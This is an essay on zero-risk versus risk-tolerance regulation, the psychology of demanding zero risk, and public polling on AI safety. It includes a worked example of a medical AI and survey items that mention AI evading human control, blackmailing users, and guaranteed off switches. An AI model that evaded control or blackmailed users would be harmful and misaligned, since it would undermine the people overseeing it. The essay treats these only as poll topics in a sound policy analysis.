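# Zero-Risk Demands and the Design of AI Safety Regulation

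## What a zero-risk standard is, and what the alternatives are

A zero-risk standard is a rule, legal or voluntary, that forbids an activity unless it carries no risk of a named harm. Such rules are uncommon because almost anything people build or sell will eventually hurt someone. The best-known example is the Delaney clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive once tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the danger at the doses people eat. Most safety law instead uses a risk-tolerance standard, which accepts some risk and sets either the amount allowed or a test for judging that amount.

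Artificial intelligence has made the choice more important. Some people ask companies to guarantee that an AI system is safe before they build or release it. A legislature that wants to meet this demand, or a company that responds with a pledge, must turn it into a rule that someone can apply. The demand does not specify which of several kinds of rule to use.

### Demands, standards, bans and goals

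Zero-risk framing presents any remaining chance of harm as unacceptable, as in "No company should release an AI system until it can guarantee that the system is safe." Such a statement doesn't bind anyone, and a person who makes it might still accept a rule that allows a very small risk. The wording alone doesn't show whether they would.

A standard is what the law or a company's own policy requires, and even one that sounds absolute can allow some risk. Walker (2001) gives an example from American food law in *Some Dangers of Taking Precautions Without Adopting the Precautionary Principle*. The FDA defines a "safe" additive as one that scientists are reasonably certain will do no harm. When Congress put a similar phrase into the law on pesticide residues, the accompanying House report explained that for carcinogens it meant a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million. The legal scholar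 Cass Sunstein, whom Giovinazzo (2006) quotes in *Defending Overstatement*, says that people who call a level of pollution safe mean that they find the remaining risk tolerable, not that there is none.

A ban forbids an act whatever its risk. If a statute forbade AI systems to prescribe opioids, for instance, an inspector enforcing it would need to find out only whether a system had done so. A zero-risk standard allows an activity once somebody shows that it carries no risk. If nobody can show this, the standard has the same effect as a ban. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* that risk "can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity is stopped". But a ban is an open decision that the activity should not happen, and legislators who vote for a zero-risk standard may not have made that decision. Most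 proposals for AI assume instead that the activity should go ahead. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, observes that risk regulation typically takes the use of a technology for granted and tries to fix its faults, and seldom considers that people might do better not to use it.

Zero risk can also be a goal rather than a standard. Sweden's road safety policy, Vision Zero, rests on the ethical position that nobody should die or suffer lifelong injury in traffic, according to the national transport administration's *This is Vision Zero*. People still die on Swedish roads, but the roads stay open. Sweden treats a death as a reason to rebuild a junction or put up a barrier, whereas under a zero-risk standard it would be a reason to close the roads.

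### Residual risk and the burden of proof

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

Suppose that a company runs an AI system that gives medical advice. Without safeguards, one answer in 100,000 would do somebody serious harm. The company adds filters, warnings and better training, and the rate falls to one in 10 million. The system gives a billion answers a year, so the expected number of people it seriously harms is

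1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 a year.

Without the safeguards, there would be 10,000 cases of harm. The safeguards have prevented 99% of them, and the remaining 100 are the residual risk. It is equally accurate to report a 99% reduction or 100 cases of harm, but people are likely to react quite differently to the two descriptions.

In practice, nobody would know the rate so exactly, so the burden of proof matters. Suppose the evidence fits a rate of one in 10 million and a rate of one in a million equally well, and the law allows the first but not the second. Under this same standard, the system stays off the market if the company must prove that it complies, but stays on if the regulator must prove a breach.

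Rules also differ in their trigger, the official finding or other event that makes their duties apply. American law on colour additives has a very low trigger. Walker explains that a maker needs approval before selling any food that contains such an additive, even if nobody has evidence that the substance is toxic. For other food ingredients, a maker may decide for itself that experts generally recognise the substance as safe, and then need not tell the FDA. A strict standard that is rarely triggered may protect people less than a loose standard that applies to everything.

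### The kinds of standard, from strictest to loosest

Under a zero-risk standard for serious harm, the company may not offer its medical system unless it eliminates all risk of such harm. If engineers made the system a thousand times safer, it would harm about one person every ten years and still fail. It would fail even if it saved thousands of lives, because the standard does not count benefits. Legislators sometimes soften such a rule with a de minimis exception, which exempts risks too small to be worth regulating. If they define "too small" with a number, the rule becomes in effect a numerical threshold.

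A numerical threshold, or risk threshold, is a likelihood and severity of harm that an activity must not exceed. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, contrast these "bright lines" with narrative standards, which use phrases such as "ample margin of safety" and leave an agency to interpret them. A number looks more definite, but much depends on its unit. The medical system would easily meet a limit of one serious harm per million answers but would exceed a limit of one per billion by a factor of a hundred.

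Most regulators who use such limits count risk per person and not per use. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE puts the most that a member of the public should have to bear, from an activity carried on in the wider interest of society, at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It regards one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. To borrow these figures, assume that every serious harm in the example is a death. Somebody who asks the system ten questions a year then runs a risk of one in a million, right at the bottom of HSE's tolerable range. Somebody with a chronic illness who asks a thousand questions a year, nearly three a day, runs a risk of 1 in 10,000, at the very top of it. (HSE itself calls its figures guidelines and not rigid benchmarks.)

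Neither figure limits the total number of deaths. If a hundred million people ask ten questions each to make up the billion answers, each person's risk is at the broadly acceptable level, yet about 100 of them die. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, which treats a single event that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE devised it for major industrial sites, and it would not cover 100 deaths in 100 different homes. To limit the total, a regulator would have to cap it directly. With a cap of 50 a year, the company would need to halve its error rate or answer half as many questions.

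Because risk estimates for AI are so poor, AI policy has a substitute for the risk threshold called a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards. The medical system might need extra controls once it could advise on prescription drugs as well as a pharmacist can, even if nobody had estimated how many people it would harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard risk thresholds as more principled and capability thresholds as easier to evaluate. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

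ALARP, which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the core of British health and safety law. It is a duty to keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A company must take a precaution unless it can show gross disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

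For the medical system, then, the company's duty depends on which precautions are still available. Suppose a second program that checks every answer about drug doses would cost £5 million a year and prevent 50 of the 100 harms. At £100,000 for each person spared, the company would have to install it. Suppose the company could also pay doctors £5 an answer to read every reply, which would prevent 45 of the remaining 50 harms. This would cost £5 billion, or about £111 million for each person spared, and the company could very probably refuse. It would then go on harming about 50 people a year within the law. HSE admits that this is "an uncomfortable thought for many people". Precautions can also cause harm, as when a filter makes the system refuse so many questions that users go to worse sources. The company could count that harm against the filter, since HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*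 allows for risks that a measure shifts onto other people.

Under a "no unreasonable risk" standard, the regulator also weighs risks against costs, but gives them equal weight and counts the benefits of the activity itself. Rosenthal and colleagues put the American statutes on toxic substances and pesticides in this category. Suppose that society values avoiding one serious harm at £2 million, and that a safeguard would cost £3 million per harm avoided. A regulator who gave costs and benefits equal weight would reject the safeguard. ALARP would probably require it, because the cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly. In the case of the 100 people, a regulator might find that the system sends 2,000 others to hospital in time each year and conclude that the risk is reasonable. Another regulator might find that the answers about children's doses do much of the harm and little of the good,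 and forbid only those. The standard's wording would support either decision.

Reasonable care, the usual test in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. It concerns conduct and sets no acceptable number of injuries. Courts normally apply it when an injured person sues, and that person must prove the failure. If the medical company tested its system properly, acted on complaints and warned users of known weaknesses, it might owe nothing to any of the 100. If it sat for six months on reports that the system was giving wrong doses for infants, it would be liable to the families harmed by that fault, even if there were only two or three. This is the one standard on the list that regularly leads to compensation. Kaminski counts the lack of compensation among the shortcomings of risk regulation, along with the loss of feedback from lawsuits.

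The loosest alternative is to require disclosure without setting a safety level. The company publishes its estimate of one serious harm in 10 million answers and carries on. The American model is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Kaminski treats it as risk regulation by democratic oversight. Any pressure to improve must come from people who read what the agency or company publishes, and there may be little such pressure. *Fig Leaves, Pipe Dreams, and Myopia*, an article on environmental law, lists warnings among the "too-easy solutions" that can persuade a society that it need do nothing more.

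The order from strict to loose is only rough, because a threshold's strictness depends on where it is set. A threshold of one harm per hundred billion answers would keep the medical system off the market, just as a zero-risk standard would. At one per million, the company could skip the £5 million checking program that ALARP requires. HSE combines a threshold with ALARP. It sets a ceiling on risk that ordinary benefits cannot justify exceeding, and applies the ALARP duty below it.

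### What can become of a rule

A rule is unworkable if nobody can comply with it. The sign of this is that every applicant fails, or that every firm in the trade is either violating the rule or operating under an exemption. But if the legislature wanted the activity to stop, universal failure is the intended result, and the rule is a successful ban even if it isn't called one.

A symbolic rule sets a goal without providing a workable way to reach it, and the outcome is symbolic when the rule stays in force but officials do not apply it. The signs of a symbolic outcome are that the activity continues and that there are hardly any listings, refusals or fines year after year. Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* describes something close to this in the part of the US Clean Air Act that covered airborne carcinogens, where very strict duties began only once the Environmental Protection Agency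 (EPA) had formally listed a pollutant as hazardous.

A rule's text alone is not enough to show that it works as a zero-risk standard. The Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set national air quality limits on health grounds without regard to cost. For a pollutant that does harm at any concentration, that would mean a limit of zero and the end of driving. Giovinazzo agrees with critics that nobody can carry out the Act as written, but he argues that Congress overstated the duty on purpose, so that the agency could not use cost or uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. The EPA did tighten its limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997, and on his account the impossible instruction produced real regulation. Whether or not he is right about what Congress intended, judging a rule requires looking at the decisions made under it.

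A rule is quietly abandoned when officials or legislators replace it or interpret it away without openly repealing it. Officials still make decisions, but they apply a different standard from the one in the text. The change usually leaves a written record, such as a guidance note that redefines a word or an exemption that grows until it covers most cases. If a statute required medical AI to carry "no risk", and the agency's handbook defined "no risk" as at most one serious harm in 10 million answers, the system in the example would get its licence.

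A rule is effective if people follow it as written and it brings the named harm below what it would otherwise have been. The signs are decisions that cite the rule, changes in what companies do, and a fall in the harm that does not also appear in places without the rule. Whether a rule counts as effective therefore depends partly on how legislators name the harm. Suppose they name it as serious harm from AI medical advice. A zero-risk standard that kept the medical system off the market would cut that harm from 100 people a year to none. If the system's former users then relied on worse advice, and 300 of them a year came to serious harm, the standard would still count as effective, even though 200 more people a year would be seriously harmed.

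## Why people and legislators ask for zero risk

Many people will pay more to remove the last of a risk than to make an equally large cut that leaves some risk behind. Psychologists call this preference zero-risk bias when it leads someone to eliminate one risk instead of reducing total risk by more. A town council would show this bias if it spent its whole road budget on cutting deaths at one junction from two a year to none, when spreading the money over ten junctions would prevent five deaths a year.

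Calling a preference for zero risk a "bias" assumes that only the total harm matters. People can have other reasons for wanting zero risk, and the experiments don't always rule those reasons out.

### Paying to remove the last of a risk

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, surveyed about 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, who used either insect spray or toilet bowl cleaner. Interviewers asked them to suppose that the spray cost $10 a bottle and the cleaner $2, and that each product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. For households with small children, one of the injuries was child poisoning. The shoppers then said how much more they would pay for safer versions. Interviewers corrected anyone who assumed that other households would benefit too and asked again,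 so the answers concern only what people would pay to protect their own household.

The differences between the answers give a price for each of three equal steps towards zero. The table, based on figures from Viscusi and colleagues, shows the average extra price per bottle for cutting both injury rates together.

| Product and household | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
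| Insect spray, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insect spray, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

Standard economic theory predicts that shoppers will pay less for the second step than for the first, because they have less money left and less danger to escape. It doesn't predict the jump at the last step. Shoppers would pay between four and eleven times as much for that step as for the second, although it prevents no more injuries. A few extreme answers don't explain the averages, since in every group at least 59% of shoppers valued the last step more than the second, and at most 11% valued it less.

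The interviewers also asked about a slightly more dangerous product, with 16 injuries of each kind instead of 15. Between 62% and 77% of shoppers, depending on the group, refused to buy it at any discount. Those who named a price wanted at least six times as much to accept an extra injury as they would have paid to avoid one. Viscusi and colleagues point out that individuals and regulatory agencies often overreact to newly discovered hazards in the same way. If so, people will make stricter demands of a new technology than of an equally dangerous old one, because they see all of the new one's risk as an increase.

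The payments were hypothetical, so the experiment is better evidence that people place special value on the last step than of how much they would actually pay for it.

### Accepting more harm in order to reach zero

A shopper who overpays for a harmless insect spray loses only money, but choosing zero risk is more troubling when it means more illness or death. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for such choices in a postal survey about Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They received 433 replies from legislators, judges, environmentalists, economists, experts on waste policy, and the heads of oil and chemical companies.

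One question described two cities with leaking landfills. The leaks would cause eight cases of cancer a year in the larger city, which had two million people, and four in the smaller city, which had one million. There was not enough money to clean up both sites fully, and respondents had to rank three plans. The first would halve the cases in each city. The second would clean up the smaller city's landfill completely and the larger city's a little. The third would concentrate on the larger city and leave some cases in both.

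In one version of the question, every plan prevented six cases, and 18% of respondents ranked the complete cleanup first. In the other version, the complete cleanup prevented five cases and the other two plans prevented six, so the complete cleanup should have come last. But 42% of respondents ranked it higher, and 11% ranked it first.

Baron and colleagues count all of the 42% as biased, which is probably too many. Someone who ranked the plans at random would put the worst one last only a third of the time, and the study had no comparison group whose worst plan left some cancer in both cities. Some of the 42% may not have done the sums. Experts and economists made the mistake least often, which could reflect less attachment to zero or more practice with such sums. Legislators were among the groups that made it most often, though fewer than one in ten of those approached replied, and staff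 could answer on a legislator's behalf.

Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020), in *Behavioral Public HR*, gave nurses in northern Italy's public health service a similar choice, between two plans for using a limited supply of vaccine against an infectious disease in two countries. One plan would reduce deaths from 8,000 to 4,000 in the first country and from 4,000 to 2,000 in the second. The other would reduce them to 7,000 in the first country and to zero in the second. The second plan would save 1,000 fewer people, but 29% of the 495 nurses who answered chose it. This test also lacked a comparison group. The use of an infectious disease makes the result harder to interpret, because a nurse might reasonably think that a country with no deaths has stopped the disease from spreading, and that this has benefits beyond the deaths counted in one year.

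In both surveys, most people chose correctly when they could see the totals side by side. The preference for zero was much more common among the shoppers in Greensboro, who priced one product at a time. Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993), in *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, found that the way options are described also matters. They offered people a choice between a large cut in one risk and smaller, equal cuts in two, with the same overall reduction. When they described the options as improvements on the present, people preferred to cut both risks equally, unless one of them could go to zero. When they described the same options as shortfalls from a world without risk, more people were indifferent. Legislatures usually take up one hazard at a time, often after an accident, so their position is closer to that of the shoppers than that of the nurses.

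The two-city question also leaves out some reasons real residents would have for wanting a complete cleanup. EPA (2017) estimates that homes near the worst American waste sites lose more than $10,000 each in value, with measurable losses three miles away or further, and assumes that a complete cleanup would restore that value. Wells at a partly cleaned site also need testing for decades, whereas testing can stop once all the waste is gone. If the money saved on testing could prevent two more cancers a year in the larger city, the complete cleanup would be the best plan in both versions of the question.

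Some respondents seem to have cared more about blame than about risk. Baron and colleagues described a company that had broken the rules and left waste where it could not harm anyone, and a second site where identical waste from a bankrupt company endangered a growing town. Cleaning up either site would cost the same. Even so, 51% of respondents preferred to make the first company clean up its harmless waste. Separately, 17% would have made a company clean up harmless waste whatever the cost, even though it had acted before any law on the subject existed. A demand for zero risk can therefore be partly a demand that whoever made a mess remove all of it, so showing that the remaining risk was tiny would not end it.

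### The certainty effect

The usual explanation for zero-risk bias is the certainty effect, which Kahneman and Tversky named in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They found that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, compared with those that are merely probable.

In one of their experiments, 80% of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family, to an 80% chance of 4,000. The researchers then divided both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% preferred the 4,000. Nobody who weights each outcome by its probability can hold both preferences, because the first implies that 3,000 pounds are worth more than four-fifths as much as 4,000 and the second implies that they are worth less. Although both chances fell by the same factor, the 3,000 pounds lost more of their appeal because they were no longer certain.

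Kahneman and Tversky also asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they were undecided about whether to insure some property at the going price, then offered them a policy at half that price. If a loss happened on an odd day of the month, the customer would pay the other half and the insurer would cover everything. If it happened on an even day, the customer would get the payment back and bear the loss. Under the standard theory, a cautious person who is only just willing to pay the full price to remove a risk should be glad to pay half the price to halve the risk, but 80% of the students refused. Kahneman and Tversky note that many ordinary precautions resemble this policy. A burglar alarm or a new set of tyres, for example, costs money and only reduces the danger.

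Their theory explains such answers with decision weights, which are the weights that people act on in place of the true probabilities. Small probabilities get weights that are too large, while a probability of zero gets a weight of exactly zero. Suppose that a shopper treats a risk of 10 in 10,000 as if it were 36 in 10,000, and a risk of 5 as if it were 30. The step from 10 to 5 then feels like a cut of

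36 − 30 = 6,

and the step from 5 to 0 feels like a cut of

30 − 0 = 30.

The last step seems five times as valuable, although each step removes the same amount of risk. These weights are invented, but the ratio is within the range that the Greensboro shoppers gave.

Viscusi and colleagues consider two other causes. Shoppers may overestimate the risk, in which case better information should weaken their demand for zero. Or they may be paying for peace of mind, because they can stop thinking about a product that has no risk. The researchers doubted the second explanation. Someone who wants to stop worrying should pay more to remove both injuries together than the combined price of removing each, since a bottle that can still cause one remains a worry. Yet shoppers without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate one insect spray injury, $1.85 to eliminate the other, and $3.78 to eliminate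 both, slightly less than the sum. Ritov and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where people were even more eager to bring a risk to zero if another risk would also disappear. So peace of mind may still be part of the explanation.

The certainty effect is well established. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* repeated the 1979 study's method with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results for 94% of the questions, though most of the effects were smaller. Those questions were about money, so it is only an inference, though a plausible one, that the same effect drives people's wish to eliminate cancers or poisonings. The rival explanations fit much of the same evidence.

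### Distrust, and harm that nobody can undo

Respondents in these experiments had to accept the researchers' risk figures, but outside the laboratory, figures come from companies and agencies that people may not believe. The National Academies cite a 1980 poll in which most people would accept a hazardous waste site only if it was more than 100 miles away, even though the pollsters had told them it would follow government safety rules and be inspected regularly. The Academies also cite a 1976 poll on nuclear power in which 58% of the public had a great deal of confidence in scientists, 39% in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and 19% in the heads of power companies.

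Even mild distrust can make a demand for zero reasonable. Suppose that an agency puts the yearly risk from a chemical plant at one in a million. A neighbour thinks that the agency is probably right, but sees a 5% chance that it has made a serious mistake and that the true risk is one in 1,000. For the neighbour, the risk is

0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 51/1,000,000,

or about 50 times the official figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the agency then announced that new equipment had halved the risk, and the neighbour's doubts stayed the same, the figure would fall only from about 51 in a million to about 50.5. Closing the plant would remove all of it.

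But this argument supports a ban, or measurement by someone the neighbour trusts, better than it supports a zero-risk standard. Such a standard would still require the distrusted agency to certify that the risk was zero, and the neighbour would have no more reason to believe that than the original estimate. People seem to sense the difference, since Ritov and colleagues found that they valued eliminating a risk less when its source was still there.

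Regulators also have reason to be stricter when harm is irreversible. If a lawnmower breaks down more often than the regulator estimated, the maker can recall it and pay for repairs, but nobody can bring back a native species that a released organism has wiped out. In such cases, it makes sense to wait for better evidence or to demand a much lower risk than usual. Demanding zero risk needs a further argument, which is usually that the stakes are as high as human extinction.

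### What legislators gain by promising zero

A legislator who supports a numerical limit has to defend the number. Suppose a bill allows a food additive with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, and 300 million people eat it at the permitted level. About 300 of them will get cancer from it, and an opponent can put that figure in an advertisement. A legislator who votes for zero gives opponents no such figure and gets the credit on the day of the vote. The difficulties come years later and fall mostly on an agency, whose staff must either refuse useful products or interpret the statute in a way that allows them. The legal scholar John Dwyer called statutes of this kind symbolic legislation.

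The American law on pesticide residues fits this account, since Congress left the one-in-a-million figure to a House report that few voters would read. But we can't tell from a law's wording why legislators voted for it. Some may share the common preference for zero risk, as the replies to the waste survey suggest. Others may choose absolute language to force a reluctant agency to act, which is how Giovinazzo explains the Clean Air Act.

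Legislators also have reason to fear the public's reaction if they speak openly about trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react to taboo trade-offs, in which somebody weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against an ordinary good such as money. Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time than of one who decided quickly, even if both saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought better of the administrator who took longer. In the first case, they were offended that the administrator had treated the question as a difficult one.

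This is a serious problem for any regulator who wants to set a tolerable level of risk, because doing so well takes long, visible deliberation about lives and money. It also gives officials a reason to describe their choices in other terms. For example, the hospital's other needs presumably include other patients, and an administrator who mentioned those patients would be describing a choice between lives, which people find tragic but don't condemn.

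Companies face the same reaction in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, also from 2000, Viscusi gave several hundred adults who were eligible for jury service accounts of a car maker that had sold a car with a dangerous design. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and had decided against the change. The mock jurors judged the company more harshly when it had made this comparison, and they awarded larger punitive damages. Their reaction is partly defensible, since a company that knows about a danger and sells the car anyway is more to blame than one that doesn't know. But they also awarded more when the company had put a higher value on each life. Greater blame can't explain this, because a higher value sets a stricter test of safety. The jurors may have started from the company's figure and gone up from there.

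Under the ALARP principle in British law, by contrast, a firm that wants to refuse a precaution against a fatal risk has to make the same comparison that the mock jurors punished. An AI company that adopted a risk threshold would have to write down how many deaths it was prepared to accept, and at what probability. If its lawyers expected to defend that document before an American jury, they might well advise the company to promise safety instead.

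## What surveys and survey experiments show about AI risk

Most people want strict rules for artificial intelligence and say they would accept long delays to get them. Polls don't establish that most people want zero risk, because pollsters rarely ask respondents to choose between no risk and a very small one. Some pollsters offer "proven safe" as an answer, but they seldom explain what would count as proof, and the number of people who choose it depends heavily on the other options.

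### How safe Australians expect AI to be

University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians in 2025 for the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

Noetel puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, and the number of deaths at about 150 a year, so anyone who would be satisfied with that record accepts some risk. But the 94% includes both people who want AI to be as safe as flying and people who want it to be safer, and some of the second group may want no risk at all. Noetel's article summarises a longer technical report, which the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates to November 2025. The article doesn't quote the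 survey question, and the wording could matter a great deal, since one person might take "AI systems" to mean a chatbot and another a machine that could escape human control.

On survey questions that named a level of risk, Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Unlike the students who refused Kahneman and Tversky's half-price insurance, these people would accept a long wait for a cut that left some risk in place. They might have waited even longer to remove the last 0.5%, but Noetel doesn't describe a question that offered that choice.

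Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. A 1% risk is enormous by the standards of safety regulation, so these respondents may not be demanding zero risk. Someone who would accept a chance of one in 10,000 for the same benefits would have given the same answer as someone who would accept no chance at all.

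The other half did not rule out a 1% risk. Since 94% of the sample expected aviation-level safety, at least

94% + 50% − 100% = 44%

must have expected that level of safety in one answer and left room for a 1% chance of catastrophe in another. They may not have contradicted themselves. The first question perhaps made them think of everyday products, and the second of a single great gamble. Even so, the amount of risk that people say they would tolerate seems to change enormously once someone mentions what they would get in return.

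### The claim of a 4,000-fold gap

Noetel compares the public's expectations with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The article concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier on AI experts' figures, and compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

The figures behind this claim are a risk per flight and a risk over about 75 years, so they can't be compared directly. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, but that ratio means very little because a person might take one flight before 2100 or a thousand. Noetel probably reached 4,000 by comparing expected deaths per year, though the article doesn't show the calculation. Multiplying aviation's 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, or about 1,640 a day, which would fill five Dreamliners with 330 people each.

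Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, lead to almost the same number. Forecasters with strong records gave a median chance of 2.13% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. If extinction means 8 billion deaths, and every lesser catastrophe kills only the minimum of 800 million, the expected number of deaths is

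0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million ≈ 44 million.

Spread over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, or just under 4,000 times the toll from aviation. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3%, which would mean about 28,000 times the aviation toll.

If this is the calculation, it compares like with like, but the result depends on how many people fly. If the number of flights doubled and each flight stayed as safe, aviation deaths would double too, and AI would be only 2,000 times riskier than flying. The comparison also changes when it is made for one person. An expected 590,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people is a yearly risk of about one in 13,500 each. Someone who takes four flights a year has a one in 7.5 million chance of dying in a crash, so for them AI is about 550 times riskier than flying. For someone who takes 40 flights a year, it is about 55 times riskier.

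The aviation figure is also a count of actual deaths, whereas the AI figure is a forecast that nobody can yet check. About two-thirds of the AI figure comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction. Noetel's broader point would hold even if the forecasters had overestimated the danger a hundredfold, because AI would still cause 40 times as many expected deaths as aviation. But a legislator who wanted to write "as safe as flying" into law would first have to decide whether to measure safety per use, per person or per year.

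### When "proven safe" is one of the answers

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Slides from the polling firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who wanted proof first. For AI that matches human experts, 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted proof first. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible.

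Respondents could take "proven safe" to mean that there is a proof a system can never fail, as a mathematician might, or that it has passed its trials. Most patients would call a drug proven safe in the second sense, even though some people will react badly to it. The same respondents' other answers suggest that many meant something like the second sense. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported rules like those for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Under pharmaceutical rules, regulators approve medicines that they know will harm some patients.

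People could also support several approaches at once, including ones that are hard to reconcile. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64% support, and "regulation like software" had even more, so at least 28% of the sample must have supported both. Yet software companies routinely release products with known faults. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% also supported unrestricted development. Many respondents seem to have judged each approach separately and approved of any that sounded reasonable.

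Respondents had also just read Bryson Gillette's descriptions of each kind of AI, which mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and rated reasons for development and reasons against it, including human extinction. This material was fairly balanced, but the poll measures the opinions of people who have just spent several minutes thinking about superhuman AI.

People's preferences are clearer when they have to choose between policies. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, offered 1,007 likely American voters three pairs of options. One option was a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, which would end only after more research to prove such systems safe. The table gives the results, from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

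| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ban until proven safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban until proven safe, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Support for almost exactly the same ban, lasting until AI is proven safe, fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Campaigners for and against a ban could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that favours their side. The institute takes the 63% mainly as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated, which seems right. It also found that support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data centre with no AI rules to one with safety requirements.

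The 66% who preferred standards were not necessarily willing to accept some risk. The option's full wording, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes guardrails for "preventing" people from using AI to create bioweapons and for preventing AI from evading human control, and it doesn't mention any remaining risk. A voter who wanted no chance of an AI-made bioweapon could have chosen this option expecting it to eliminate that risk.

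The institute also found that 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a "guaranteed" off switch. Voters could only agree or disagree, and they weren't told what a guarantee would cost or whether engineers could provide one. Support might have been just as high for a switch that worked 999,999 times in a million, but the institute didn't test a version of the question without the word "guaranteed". Support for government testing for national security risks was 59% when the institute presented arguments on both sides.

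Earlier questions can also influence answers. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asks about AI that develops biological weapons or blackmails its users, and the next question asks whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before release.

Some well-known polls include no questions about trade-offs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to say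 how much innovation they would give up for a little more control.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars make the question easier to answer, because people can compare them with human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some respondents judging self-driving cars and others judging ordinary ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for the same number of people to find the risk tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. These standards are strict, but self-driving cars could meet them and still sometimes kill people.

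In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. Across three studies with 4,566 participants, they found that people distrust algorithms and that most believe they drive better than average. A driver who thinks their own crash risk is half the average would want a self-driving car to be at least twice as safe as the average driver, just to match their own driving. This explains why people might refuse to ride in a self-driving car, but not what they think the law should allow, since the same driver might be glad to see worse drivers use one.

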